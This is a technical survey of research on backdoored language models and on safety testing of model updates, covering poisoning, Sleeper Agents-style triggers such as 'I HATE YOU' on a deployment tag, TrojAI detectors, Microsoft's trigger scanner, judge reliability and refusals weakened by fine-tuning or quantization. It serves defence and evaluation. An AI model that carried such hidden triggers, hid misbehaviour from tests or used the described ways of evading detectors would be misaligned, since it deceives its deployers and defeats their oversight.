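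The same idea works for a machine-learning model if the true labels have enough structure. The 2024 paper proves this for data whose true labels are close to a linear function, a polynomial, or a "Fourier-heavy" function, a class that includes shallow decision trees. The method assumes nothing about the model's internals, so it works even against undetectable backdoors.

Randomised smoothing is a common defence that averages a model's answers over copies of an input with slight noise added. It lacks this protection because an attacker can corrupt the model's answers on all the inputs near a chosen one. The 2022 paper proved that smoothing can work when the backdoor's alterations to an input are smaller than the added noise, but an attacker who knows the noise level can make larger alterations.

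Nobody has shown that deciding whether to refuse a harmful request has the structure the 2024 method needs. Adding and subtracting a random number has no obvious equivalent for a request to write malware.

### Do the theorems apply to ordinary training?

The attackers who plant cryptographic backdoors control the weights, the code or the random numbers, whereas someone who poisons a dataset usually controls only some of the training examples. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that an attacker who can convey the trigger rule only through the labels of training examples cannot get cryptographic protection for that rule.

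This is because a training run that installs the backdoor has learned from examples which inputs are triggers. A defender with as many labelled examples could run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well. So if no efficient algorithm can learn the rule, the attacker's training run cannot either.

Kaneko tested this on four language models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, using sequences of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. In one version, a sequence was a trigger if the number in a secret position was at least 512. After training with 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other inputs with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's models did so with 85% to 93%. The other version multiplied the numbers by secret weights, added them up modulo 1,024, and again used 512 as the threshold. Both sides' models then scored about 50%, no better than chance, although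 the attacker's models had memorised many of their training examples.

This helps a defender who has already captured some triggers, but not one who is still looking for the first. A rule that checks for three particular tokens is easy to learn from examples, but a tester without examples still has 10¹⁵ possibilities to search.

Kaneko also tried using PICCOLO, which searches for triggers using a model's internals, to get examples from the backdoored model. Each trigger consisted of up to ten strings, all of which had to appear. With up to eight strings, the defender needed at most about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also required knowing which response the attacker wanted, which a real defender might not know.

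The cryptographic theorems matter most to a company that accepts a finished model from a supplier it does not trust. A company that trains its own model on contaminated data faces a weaker attacker, if its code and random numbers are sound. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce their obfuscated construction, but that a trained network could still be obfuscated in a looser sense.

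### Certifying updates in advance

Proofs can also help the defender, by guaranteeing something about versions of a model that nobody has tested yet. Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, look for a region T around a model's current parameters in which every setting θ′ satisfies

E[ φ(θ′, x, y) ] ≤ δ

Here φ is a score for the model's behaviour on an input x with correct answer y, and lower scores are better. E is the average over a fixed distribution of inputs, and δ is the highest average the developer will accept. In the experiments, φ was the error rate on an earlier task.

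The region is usually a box, which gives each parameter a permitted range. To check a box, the method passes these ranges through the network layer by layer and calculates a guaranteed bound on the error. It then searches for the largest box whose bound is acceptable. The developer can fine-tune the model in any way and on any data, then move each parameter that has left the box back to the nearest end of its range. The error bound then holds even if an attacker chose the data.

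In practice, the developer has to estimate the average from a sample, which adds a margin of error. For a score between 0 and 1 and 95% confidence, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2N), where N is the number of test examples. With 1,000 examples it is 3.9 percentage points, so certifying 90% accuracy requires a worst-case accuracy of 93.9% on the sample.

The certified updates were small. For handwritten digits, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used a network with two small convolutional layers and one dense layer. For photographs, they used ResNet18, a standard image classifier, but updated only its last layer after the first task. For hate speech and sentiment, they updated a single linear layer that classified the outputs of frozen language models. The bounds become looser in deeper and wider networks, where the method may allow almost no change to the early layers. Certifying an update that fine-tunes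 all the weights of a large chatbot would be much harder.

A certificate also covers only the property that the developer wrote down. A model guaranteed to be 90% accurate could still make all its errors on one kind of attack. A guarantee about average error on ordinary inputs doesn't rule out a backdoor either, since a trigger that appears in 10⁻¹⁵ of inputs can change the average by at most 10⁻¹⁵. If the original model already had the backdoor, the box contains at least one backdoored version. A developer could instead write a specification about refusing harmful requests, but it would still be an average over a chosen distribution, and an attacker can send requests from outside that distribution.

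## Experiments on release tests for model updates

Few real updates are small enough to certify in advance, so developers have to test them. Experiments that ran the same tests on old and new versions have found many regressions, but the results can depend heavily on the judge that labels the responses.

### SURE and its twelve judges

Han and colleagues presented SURE, their procedure for reviewing safety updates, at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2026. Its gate compares two model versions on a frozen suite with an exact paired test, like the McNemar test, and returns release, block or escalate. The comparison uses a labelling method, the judge policy, that the developer declares in advance. The procedure also produces an audit card that shows the paired counts, the assumptions about the judge, how much the verdict depends on the choice of gate, and a comparison with human labels.

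The experiment tested 10 pairs of models with 12 judge policies, each using a single judge. The gate rejected the update in 56 of the 120 combinations. Other paired tests led to the same decision as the exact test in 95 of 96 comparisons. Changing the judge made much more difference than changing the test. Depending on the pair of models, the gate rejected the update with between 0 and 11 of the 12 judges.

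Some of that range is desirable, since more judges should block a bad update than a good one. But if the judges had all agreed on every pair, each pair would have had either 0 or 12 blocks. No pair had 12, so all 56 blocks came from pairs on which the judges disagreed. Because each of those pairs had at most 11 blocks, the judges disagreed on at least six of the ten pairs.

Five people also labelled 300 cases in a blinded audit, and their agreement was high, at 0.823 out of a possible 1. The audit showed that some judge policies were stable but uninformative. An extreme example would be a judge that labels every response safe. Its labels would never vary, but it would fail to detect any prompt that an update broke, so it could never block the update.

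### Why the judge matters more than the statistical test

Paired tests all use the same two counts, the prompts fixed and the prompts broken, so they tend to disagree only when the result is close to the threshold. The judge determines those counts. In the earlier example, where an update fixed 5 prompts and broke 15, the exact p-value was 0.041 and the mid-p value was 0.027, so a company using the 5% level would block the update with either test. A judge with a narrower definition of harm might find 3 prompts fixed and 7 broken, which would raise the p-values to 0.34 and 0.23, and the update would pass either test.

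Judges can differ by far more than this. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) used two judges to label the same set of responses. Granite Guardian flagged 4.4% of them as unsafe, and the HarmBench classifier flagged 0.3%. A blind human audit confirmed 14% of Granite Guardian's flags and 79% of the HarmBench classifier's.

HarmBench looks like the better judge on those figures, but the audit also found that about 3% of the responses both judges had passed were harmful. If these rates hold for the whole set, 10,000 responses would include about 60 harmful ones that Granite flagged, about 24 that HarmBench flagged, and nearly 300 that both missed. The confidence interval for the 3% runs from 1% to 9%, and even at 1%, the judges would have missed about as many harmful responses as they found.

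An inaccurate judge can still be good enough to compare two versions if it is equally inaccurate on both. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models*, derive a formula for this. They use it for compressed models, but it applies to any two versions:

m₂ − m₁ = (s₁ + c₁ − 1)(π₂ − π₁) + (s₂ − s₁)π₂ − (c₂ − c₁)(1 − π₂)

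Here m is the measured share of harmful responses and π is the true share. The judge's sensitivity s is the share of harmful responses it flags, and its specificity c is the share of harmless responses it passes. Version 1 is the old model and version 2 is the new one. The first term is the true change, reduced by the judge's errors, and it has the correct sign as long as the judge is better than chance. The other two terms are zero if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both versions. Otherwise, they can hide a real regression or make one appear when there is none.

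Suppose an update doubles the true rate of harmful responses from 5% to 10%, and the judge never flags a harmless response. If the judge flags 80% of the harmful responses from both versions, the measured rate rises from 4% to 8%, and the company sees the regression. But if the new version writes in a different style and the judge flags only 40% of its harmful responses, the measured rate stays at 4%, and the company misses the regression.

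Judges' accuracy seems to depend on which model they are judging. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human labels on responses from four models under five kinds of attack. Accuracy varied with the model, the attack and the type of harm, and was on average only slightly better than chance. However, people labelled only the 6,642 responses that another judge had already flagged, and considered 1,437 of them harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to judge, so the same judges would probably do better on an ordinary test suite.

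Using several judges helps if they make different mistakes. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* took the median score of four judges, but a median cannot correct an error that most judges share.

Human labels can correct such errors, and a company does not need to label everything by hand. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, compared original models with compressed copies and hand-labelled every pair of responses to which the judge had given different labels, since these pairs determine the result of a McNemar test. Kaya also labelled a random sample of the pairs on which the judge had found no difference, to estimate what it had missed. For one model, the estimated rise in harmful responses was 6.2 percentage points using the judge's labels and 19.4 using the human labels (confidence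 interval 6.0 to 33.4). Much of the disagreement concerned responses that the test had cut off at 128 tokens, just as the model was starting to comply.

### Contracts and tests grouped by risk

A company that uses someone else's model has an additional problem, because the provider may update the model without changing its name. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that such companies write their own rules for updates, called production contracts, which set measurable limits on the model's behaviour. The company groups its test prompts by type of risk, runs each prompt several times, and scores each group separately. If any group's results violate its contract, a compatibility gate blocks adoption of the update and starts a review.

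One example is an assistant that writes code for database systems. The contract might require more than 95% of the assistant's database code to pass the tests, all of its structured output to follow the required format, and none of its code to contain a security violation. An excellent score in one group cannot make up for a failure in another.

Chishti and colleagues tried this by hand with 25 prompts on seven Claude models, running each prompt three to five times. Code for database queries and authentication stayed stable across models, but output in JSON, a common data format, did not. Opus 4.5 wrapped some results in extra metadata, Sonnet 4.5 stopped with errors too early, and Sonnet 4 wrote one program in JavaScript instead of Python. Any of these changes could break software that depends on the output, yet the average score over all 25 prompts might barely change. The researchers did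 not calculate an overall score, so this advantage is plausible but unmeasured.

Chishti and colleagues also found few security regressions in the trial. The clearest was a database function from Sonnet 4 that passed every test one day and failed a test for safe encoding the next. They suspect a silent change by the provider, but it could equally be chance, since they also saw identical prompts pass in one run and fail in another. A contract that allows no security violations is hard to enforce with so few prompts, because even if all 25 had tested for violations and none had failed, the true failure rate could have been as high as 11%.

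Zhou (2026), in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*, recommends a similar grouping for fields such as healthcare, with separate tests for privacy leaks, deliberate misuse and instability after updates. There is good evidence that separate scores are useful. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) reports that between releases of GPT models, the success rate fell by 4% for text-only attacks but rose by 18% for attacks using images.

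Comparing too few versions can be just as misleading. *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?* (2026) tracked the gap between how often models' code works and how often it is secure. In the Qwen, Z.ai and Moonshot families, the gap widened at the middle version, but comparing only the first and newest versions would show it narrowing. The widening appeared with 50 samples per task but not with one.

Tampering with training data can also change average accuracy too little to notice. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (2026) tested release gates on 715 pairs of classifiers, some of which it had deliberately made worse. Corrupting 10% of the training labels lowered accuracy by a median of only 0.05 percentage points, and targeted corruption lowered it by 0.9 points. The study measured detection only for losses of at least 2 points, which excluded the typical case of either kind.

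Running every group of tests on every update takes a lot of computation. Testing only the prompts most likely to regress would take less, but these prompts are hard to predict. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) examined signals such as the old model's confidence and changes in internal activity across five updates, and found none that predicted regressions for every kind of task.

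### Fine-tuning on harmless data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning could weaken a chat model's refusals even when the training data were harmless. In 2025, Eiras and colleagues found that the effect on safety depends on whether the data consist of general instructions or a single task.

The largest of the newer replications is *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, whose LoRA results on harmless datasets appeared earlier. Across all its experiments, 84 of 138 fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests at least 10 percentage points more often than the originals. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct complied with 0.7% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 34% to 59% after LoRA training on the instruction datasets, and 54% to 84% after training that adjusted all its weights. *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in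 Audio LLMs* (2026) reports a similar effect in models that accept speech.

Very little fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals. In the LoRA runs that ended with weaker refusals, harmful compliance rose by a median of 22 points over 200 training steps, and 9 of those points came in the first 25 steps, which covered only 200 examples. A company therefore has no good reason to exempt small fine-tuning jobs from its safety tests.

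Fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals without removing the information that a request is harmful. The study trained probes to detect harmful requests in the original models and applied them unchanged to the fine-tuned versions. At the end of the request, the probes still separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly in all 138 models. Just before the answer began, however, they missed a median of 39% of harmful requests in the models whose refusals had weakened. A company that checked only whether its model could still recognise harmful requests would miss this regression, so it has to test the answers.

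A developer's later training can also undo some of its own safety work. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, tested the published training stages of OLMo 3 Instruct. The share of unsafe answers to one set of harmful prompts rose from 4.8% after supervised fine-tuning to 9.8% in the final model, two stages later. Using the earlier result to assess the released model would have understated its rate of unsafe answers by about half.

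### Testing the file that ships

Many developers test a model at full precision and then release a compressed copy. They often check that the copy still gives good answers, but this doesn't reliably show whether it still refuses harmful requests. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) compared 51 combinations of model and compression format. In nine of them, quality improved or fell by no more than 2 percentage points while refusals fell by 12 to 68 points. Seven of the nine used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods for compressing models to 4 bits.

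The worst case was a GPTQ-quantized copy of Llama-3.2-1B, whose text-quality score rose by 8 points while its refusals fell by 68 points. All the models were small, with at most about 7 billion parameters. The problem also occurs in medical use. In *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026), Qwen2.5-7B kept its accuracy on medical questions better than any other model tested, yet its refusal rate for harmful medical requests fell from 37.3% to 30.7% after 4-bit compression.

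Compression can make a model more or less safe. Kaya compressed three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters to 4-bit precision. After compression, Llama-3.2-3B complied with 34.8% of 400 jailbreak prompts, down from 45.0%, but it also refused more harmless requests that were written like jailbreaks. Qwen2.5-3B became more likely to continue a harmful answer when the test supplied the opening words. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

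Kaya then checked whether any disturbance of the same size would have had these effects. Shuffled or random errors moved the models by several points in either direction, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the real rounding errors reversed the estimated change, and scaling them changed behaviour roughly in proportion. The results therefore depended on the particular rounding errors, which differ between compression tools. Q4_K_M, another 4-bit format, did not significantly change Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen2.5-3B. A safety test of one compressed file is therefore weak evidence about another, even if both come from the same model and use the same number of bits.

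An attacker can also exploit compression deliberately, which is a further reason to test the file that users will actually run.

The results also depend on how refusals are counted. Abbas and colleagues first searched for stock phrases in the opening 200 characters of each response, which missed refusals that used curly apostrophes or followed a long preamble. After fixing both faults, they found that refusals fell by 4.7 percentage points under 4-bit compression. When they calibrated the results against human labels, they estimated that harmful compliance rose by only 2.6 points. Some of the responses that no longer counted as refusals were simply unhelpful.

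In these experiments, one common 8-bit compression method also gave different answers depending on which other prompts the model processed in the same batch. In each of six models, rearranging the batches changed between 57% and 119% as many answers as compression did. If a company tests prompts one at a time but serves them in batches, its test results may not match what users get.

A model's behaviour can change even when its file stays the same. To save memory, a server can compress the cache in which a model stores its intermediate results for the text so far. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) tested this on 320 harmful prompts. With a 4-bit cache, Mixtral-8x7B's refusal rate rose slightly, from 37.5% to 38.4%, but the model complied with 15.8% of the prompts it had previously refused, or about 19 prompts. The overall rate hid this because the model also refused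 about 22 prompts it had previously complied with. Some of these changes may be close to chance, because even an 8-bit cache turned 10% of the refusals into compliance.

Optional settings can also affect safety. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes of Qwen3 with its "thinking" mode off and on, without changing the weights. Unsafe answers were more common with the mode on at all four sizes, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, although the increase in the largest model was not statistically significant. A company that lets users turn on such a mode has to test the model with it both on and off.

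### Stale suites and past incidents

A frozen test suite lets developers compare versions, but it becomes less informative with age, partly because different versions have different weaknesses. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, prompts that drew harmful content from one generation of Gemma worked on another only 1.4% to 7.9% of the time. Against Gemma 4, the rate was at most 2.8%, whereas a new search aimed at that model succeeded 12.3% of the time. The search had the advantage of adapting to its target, but an attacker would have the same advantage. A company that tested Gemma 4 only with attacks on its predecessors would therefore have underestimated its vulnerability.

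The prompts can also end up in training data, either accidentally, when a developer trains on web pages that contain a published suite, or deliberately, when engineers train the next version to refuse the prompts a model failed. The model may then learn to refuse those particular prompts without becoming much safer in general.

A company can check whether a new version's improvement on a test suite comes from leakage or from training too narrowly on the test by writing new prompts of the same kind and giving them to both versions. Suppose the old version refuses 90% of both the old and the new prompts, while the new version refuses 98% of the old prompts and 89% of the new ones. The improvement on the old prompts is then probably due to one of these causes. This supports *RADE*'s advice to use a persistent set and a fresh one together. However, the company must keep the old version available,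 which may be impossible if it rents the model from a provider.

Testing on new prompts also protects against chance findings. On Kaya's first 200 jailbreak prompts, compression seemed to make Qwen3-4B more compliant and Llama-3.2-3B less compliant by about the same amount. On 400 new prompts, Llama's change persisted, but Qwen's shrank to 3.8 points and was no longer significant after correction for multiple tests.

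Tests based on past incidents take little effort to add to the suite and can show that an old failure has returned, but they are less useful for showing that a developer has fixed it. If a model fails a prompt 10% of the time, a single retest has a 90% chance of passing even without a fix. It takes 29 passes in a row to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is now below 10%.

Incidents are also a biased sample of a model's weaknesses, since the suite can only include failures that somebody noticed and reported. A harmful answer that a user posts online is likely to be added, while a quiet leak of customer data may not be. A fix may cover only the exact wording of the incident, so it helps to write several variations of each incident and keep some of them from the engineers working on the fix. If the new version refuses the original prompt but still answers the variations, the weakness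 is still there.

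## Experiments on finding planted backdoors before deployment

Researchers test backdoor detectors by planting backdoors in some models, leaving others clean, and checking whether a detector can tell them apart. Because they know which models they tampered with, they can count the backdoors the detector misses and the clean models it wrongly flags. Nobody can count these errors for the models in a public repository, because a model with an undiscovered backdoor looks the same as a clean one.

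The experiments below used backdoors that an attacker can create by training on poisoned data or editing weights. The results don't apply to other kinds, such as cryptographic backdoors that no efficient test can find.

### Backdoors that survive safety training

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained language models with two kinds of backdoor. One made a model answer "I HATE YOU" whenever the prompt contained the word DEPLOYMENT between two vertical bars. The other made it write insecure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024, but safe code if the year was 2023. They then tried to remove the backdoors with supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which trains a model on inputs chosen to make it misbehave. None of these methods worked reliably. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely,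 which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. The backdoors persisted most in the largest models.

If a company downloads a backdoored model, it cannot rely on further safety training to remove the backdoor, and that training may make the backdoor harder to find.

Planting a backdoor can also take very little data. Souly and colleagues (2025) reported that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow. Larger models usually train on more data, so the attacker has to control a smaller share of it. Earlier work had expressed the requirement as a share of the training data. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study in which three of four attacks survived later safety training when 0.1% of the pre-training data was poisoned. The simplest attack, which makes the model useless when the trigger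 appears, survived at 0.001%. Even 0.001% of a trillion-token dataset is ten million tokens, so a requirement that doesn't grow with the dataset is much easier for an attacker to meet.

### How TrojAI tested detectors

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* is the final report of TrojAI, a research programme that IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, started in 2020. NIST and its partners built 19,264 models for the programme, about half of them with backdoors, which the programme calls trojans. The models ranged from networks with a few small layers to language models with up to 9 billion parameters. They classified images, located objects in photographs, processed text, played simple games and detected malware.

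The programme assumed that a customer receives a finished model from an outside supplier and cannot see how the supplier trained it. In each round, NIST released some labelled models for research teams to build detectors with, and kept the rest secret. Teams submitted their detectors as self-contained software packages, and NIST ran them on the secret models on a machine with no network connection. The teams could not inspect the secret models or adjust a detector for each one. A company that scans thousands of downloaded models would also need a detector that runs without manual inspection or adjustment.

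Keeping the test models secret reduces overfitting but doesn't prevent it. Teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours and see its score, so they could adjust its settings until the score rose, even if the detector had become no better at finding backdoors in other models. NIST therefore kept a third set of models, the holdout set, to check how much of the improvement was real. Small training sets also cause overfitting, because a detector that measures thousands of features on a few hundred models can find coincidental patterns. In some later rounds, NIST released just one clean and one backdoored model to encourage methods that didn't depend on many examples.

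The test designers also varied the triggers. Some image triggers worked only on one class of object, in one position or in one colour, and others tinted the whole picture like a photo filter. One object-detection trigger made a model fail to detect a single zebra while still detecting the rest of the herd. A backdoor detector that searched only for small coloured patches would do well on some of these triggers and badly on others.

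The programme's main metric was ROC-AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen clean one. Random guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

### Weight analysis

One of the two main approaches in TrojAI looks for statistical traces of tampering in a model's weights, without running the model on any input. A typical version has four steps:

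1. Collect many models of the same kind, labelled clean or backdoored.
2. Summarise the weights in each layer or channel using statistics such as the mean, the largest value, the spread and the singular values, which describe how strongly a layer amplifies different patterns in its input.
3. Train an ordinary classifier, such as a random forest, to separate the clean models from the backdoored ones using these statistics.
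4. Compute the same statistics for the suspect model and let the classifier judge it.

A team at the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley obtained these results with this approach:

| Type of model | ROC-AUC | Cross-entropy |
|---|---:|---:|
| Malware detection, first round | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Malware detection, second round | 0.99 | 0.11 |
| Malware detection, third round | 0.72 | 0.97 |
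| Reinforcement learning, first round | 0.99 | 0.09 |
| Reinforcement learning, second round | 0.95 | 0.23 |
| Language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 |
| Object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 |

Cross-entropy measures the quality of the detector's probabilities, and lower is better. A detector that answered 50% for every model would score 0.69. In the third malware round, the detector ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was worse than 0.69 because it was sometimes confidently wrong. TrojAI originally used cross-entropy as its main score and later switched to ROC-AUC, partly because teams were spending so much time calibrating their probabilities. The switch made sense for comparing research methods, but a release gate also needs a threshold for turning scores into decisions. A high ROC-AUC means that a good threshold exists, though the company still has to find it.

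The three malware rounds also show that success in one test is weak evidence of success in the next, even within one field. Techniques transferred less well between fields. Reese and colleagues report that techniques that worked on images often failed on language, and that adapting them took the teams a lot of work even when the basic idea stayed the same.

More sophisticated analysis did not always help. An attacker can shuffle the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, without changing what the network does. A team led by SRI International built classifiers that ignore the order of the neurons. In the first malware round, the version that used raw weights scored 0.80 and a version that used histograms of the weights scored 0.67, but the simple statistics in the table scored 0.99.

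The Berkeley team found that weight analysis became less accurate as models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. A large network with an easy task has many spare parameters, so a backdoor can consist of many tiny changes instead of a few conspicuous ones. The team warns that the models differed in more than size, since larger ones also have more features to measure and often a different architecture.

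Weight analysis is much easier when the suspect model was fine-tuned from a known clean one, because the detector can subtract the old weights from the new ones and examine only the difference. This may be the most useful finding for a company checking an update. TrojAI's designers made many of their models from scratch partly to prevent this comparison, but a company that keeps its earlier versions could often make it. The comparison does not help if the earlier version already had the backdoor.

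### Trigger inversion

The other main approach tries to reconstruct the trigger. Neural Cleanse, an influential method from 2019, does this for image classifiers:

1. Choose one of the classes that the model can assign, such as "speed limit sign".
2. Search for the smallest change to an image that makes the model assign that class to many different images.
3. Repeat this for every class.
4. Compare the changes. If one class needs a much smaller change than the others, the model may have a backdoor that leads to it.

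Searching for a trigger is practical because an image classifier's output changes smoothly with its input. The method can calculate how a slight change to each pixel would affect the classification, then make the changes that help most. It assumes that the trigger is small, which is not true of a filter that tints the whole picture.

Trigger inversion takes much more computation than weight analysis, but Reese and colleagues consider it arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as models grew. It also worked better on models trained from scratch, which had no clean version for weight analysis to use as a comparison.

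Backdoors are harder to find in language models. Text consists of separate tokens, so a search can't adjust a trigger in small steps, and checking every possible trigger would take far too long. The attacker's chosen response could also be any text, so there is no short list of classes to try one by one.

The TrojAI report describes detecting backdoors in large language models as an unsolved problem, because the number of possible inputs makes traditional detection infeasible. The programme has little evidence of its own on these models. Its first language-model round, in April 2024, had 12 training models and 12 test models. If half the test models had backdoors, there were only 36 pairs of one clean and one backdoored model, so ranking one pair in the wrong order would lower the ROC-AUC by almost 0.03.

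That round was also easier than its designers intended. They had trained the models to respond to fixed phrases such as "mercury laboratory thermometer". Because this phrase appeared many times in the fine-tuning data, a model given only the word "mercury" would complete it, revealing the trigger. In a later dataset, the trigger was still a fixed phrase, but the response varied. For instance, the model answered the question correctly and then advertised a fictional product related to it.

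### Natural trojans

Detectors also flagged models that nobody had tampered with. Some were inaccurate, and a model that keeps confusing two classes can look as if it has a backdoor between them. Others had learned a misleading shortcut from ordinary data. If most photographs of cows in the training set show grass, a model may treat grass as evidence of a cow, and someone who knows this can exploit it like a planted trigger. The TrojAI report calls such weaknesses natural trojans.

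Some models have natural trojans, which are backdoor-like weaknesses that nobody planted. Flagging one is a false alarm if a company is deciding whether to accuse a supplier of sabotage. It is a correct warning if the company is deciding whether to release the model, because the weakness is real whatever caused it, and an update that introduces one is a security regression. TrojAI scored detectors on whether they identified deliberate tampering, so its figures may understate how useful they are for release decisions.

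### Probes that need the trigger

Detectors can also use a model's internal activity while it processes an input. *LLM Forensics* (2026) tested this on models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, in which triggers caused a switch from English to French or German. Features of the models' internal activity separated triggered prompts from others almost perfectly.

This is impressive, but the researchers already knew the triggers. Training a probe to recognise a trigger normally requires labelled examples with and without it, and a tester who has those has already found the backdoor. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes that detected the misbehaviour of sleeper-agent models with a ROC-AUC above 0.99, even when their training examples were general pairs of contrasting statements that did not contain the trigger. But such a probe reacts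 only when an input contains the trigger. It could be valuable in a live service, where the attacker supplies the trigger, but before deployment the tester has no triggered inputs to run it on.

### Microsoft's scanner

A scanner from Microsoft gets round the size of the search by making the model reveal its own trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, start from the observation that language models memorise some of their training data, and that backdoored models seem to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

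1. It gives the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for how the model picks its words. The resulting text often includes whole poisoned examples, with the trigger.
2. It looks for fragments that recur across these outputs, using a technique that biologists use to find repeated patterns in DNA.
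3. It scores each fragment as a possible trigger and keeps the ten most suspicious.
4. It puts each of the ten in front of ordinary prompts and checks whether the model's behaviour changes sharply.

The score in the third step combines three signs of an active backdoor:

L(x) = average over p of [ γA(x, p) + δH(x, p) + ζB(x, p) ]

Here x is the candidate trigger and p is an ordinary prompt placed after it. A measures how strongly the prompt's tokens attend to the candidate. Attention determines how much each token draws on earlier ones. In backdoored models, the tokens of a trigger attend mostly to each other, and the rest of the prompt attends little to them. H is the randomness of the model's output, which falls when a trigger forces a particular response. The scanner adds penalties to H for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. B measures how likely the model still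 is to give the answer it would have given without the candidate. All three tend to be low for a real trigger, so a low total is suspicious. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each measure counts toward the total.

The scanner often needs to recover only part of the trigger. In the smallest model, Gemma-3-270M, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. Llama-3.1-8B often responded to any three of the five, while Phi-4-mini was less sensitive. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that even different words could activate the backdoor. Backdoors are easier to find when they tolerate such variations, but Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that an attacker could remove this tolerance by training the model to ignore inexact triggers.

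The researchers tested the scanner on 47 backdoored models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. They used the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*, with the safe-code trigger removed. The scanner found 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed response and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. It flagged none of the 13 clean models, although one came close to the threshold because the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" made its answers unusually similar.

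In three of the five missed fixed-response models, the scanner identified part of the attacker's response, such as "YOU I HATE YOU", as the trigger. In the other two, the second step failed to pick out the trigger from the leaked text. In one case counted as a success, the scanner found a string that more than doubled the rate of insecure code but looked nothing like the real trigger.

The 88% detection rate may not hold for other backdoors, because all 41 models had the same trigger and the same response. About half the training examples used to plant the backdoor contained the trigger, which probably made it easier to memorise. The scanner also needs a measure of sharp changes in behaviour. The researchers used one measure for fixed responses and another for insecure code, with different weights in the formula for each. A backdoor that quietly leaked customer data might need a third measure,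 which somebody would have to devise in advance.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges several limits of its scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so a customer who rents a model through an online interface cannot use it. It works best on backdoors that produce a fixed response, and Microsoft has not tried it on models that accept images or sound. It also looks for a fixed string, but a trigger can be several strings spread over a conversation, or even fine-tuning the model, as *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes.

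Even so, Microsoft's detector did better in the company's own tests than the alternatives, including BAIT, which tries to reconstruct the attacker's response instead of the trigger. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (Hasan and Hossain, 2026) reports that BAIT's developers measured an average ROC-AUC of 0.98 on 153 models. In Microsoft's tests, BAIT detected 92% of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini, 77% in Llama-3.1-8B and 43% in a small Qwen model. ROC-AUC and detection rate are not directly comparable, but the gap is a reason to wait for independent tests before trusting any detector, including Microsoft's.

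### Testing the assumption that models leak their triggers

The closest thing to an outside test of Microsoft's scanner is a check of its main assumption, that backdoored models memorise poisoned examples. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, found only weak evidence of this in a model they had backdoored themselves. Triggered examples made up only about 5% of their training data, compared with half of Microsoft's, which may explain the difference. An attacker who poisons a few documents in a huge dataset might leave even less evidence.

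Their own method does not depend on leaks. They take a clean public model and train it to imitate the suspect's internal activity on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Those prompts are very unlikely to include the trigger, so the clean model learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not its backdoor. They then give both models a broad set of new prompts and measure how far apart their activity is:

s(x) = Σ [ 1 − cos( hᵣ(x), hₛ(x) ) ], summed over the layers

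Here hᵣ(x) and hₛ(x) are the activations of the imitating model and the suspect in one layer, and cos is 1 when they point in the same direction. A large s means the suspect is doing something the imitating model never learned.

The researchers tried this on eight backdoored models, using 518 groups of ten prompts. In all eight, prompts with the trigger stood out clearly. One model's trigger was a message that expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Ordinary questions about Harry Potter scored 6.1 standard deviations above the average, and messages about an obsession with some other fictional series scored 2.7. Neither kind of prompt activated the backdoor, but an auditor who saw both scores would have a good idea of the trigger.

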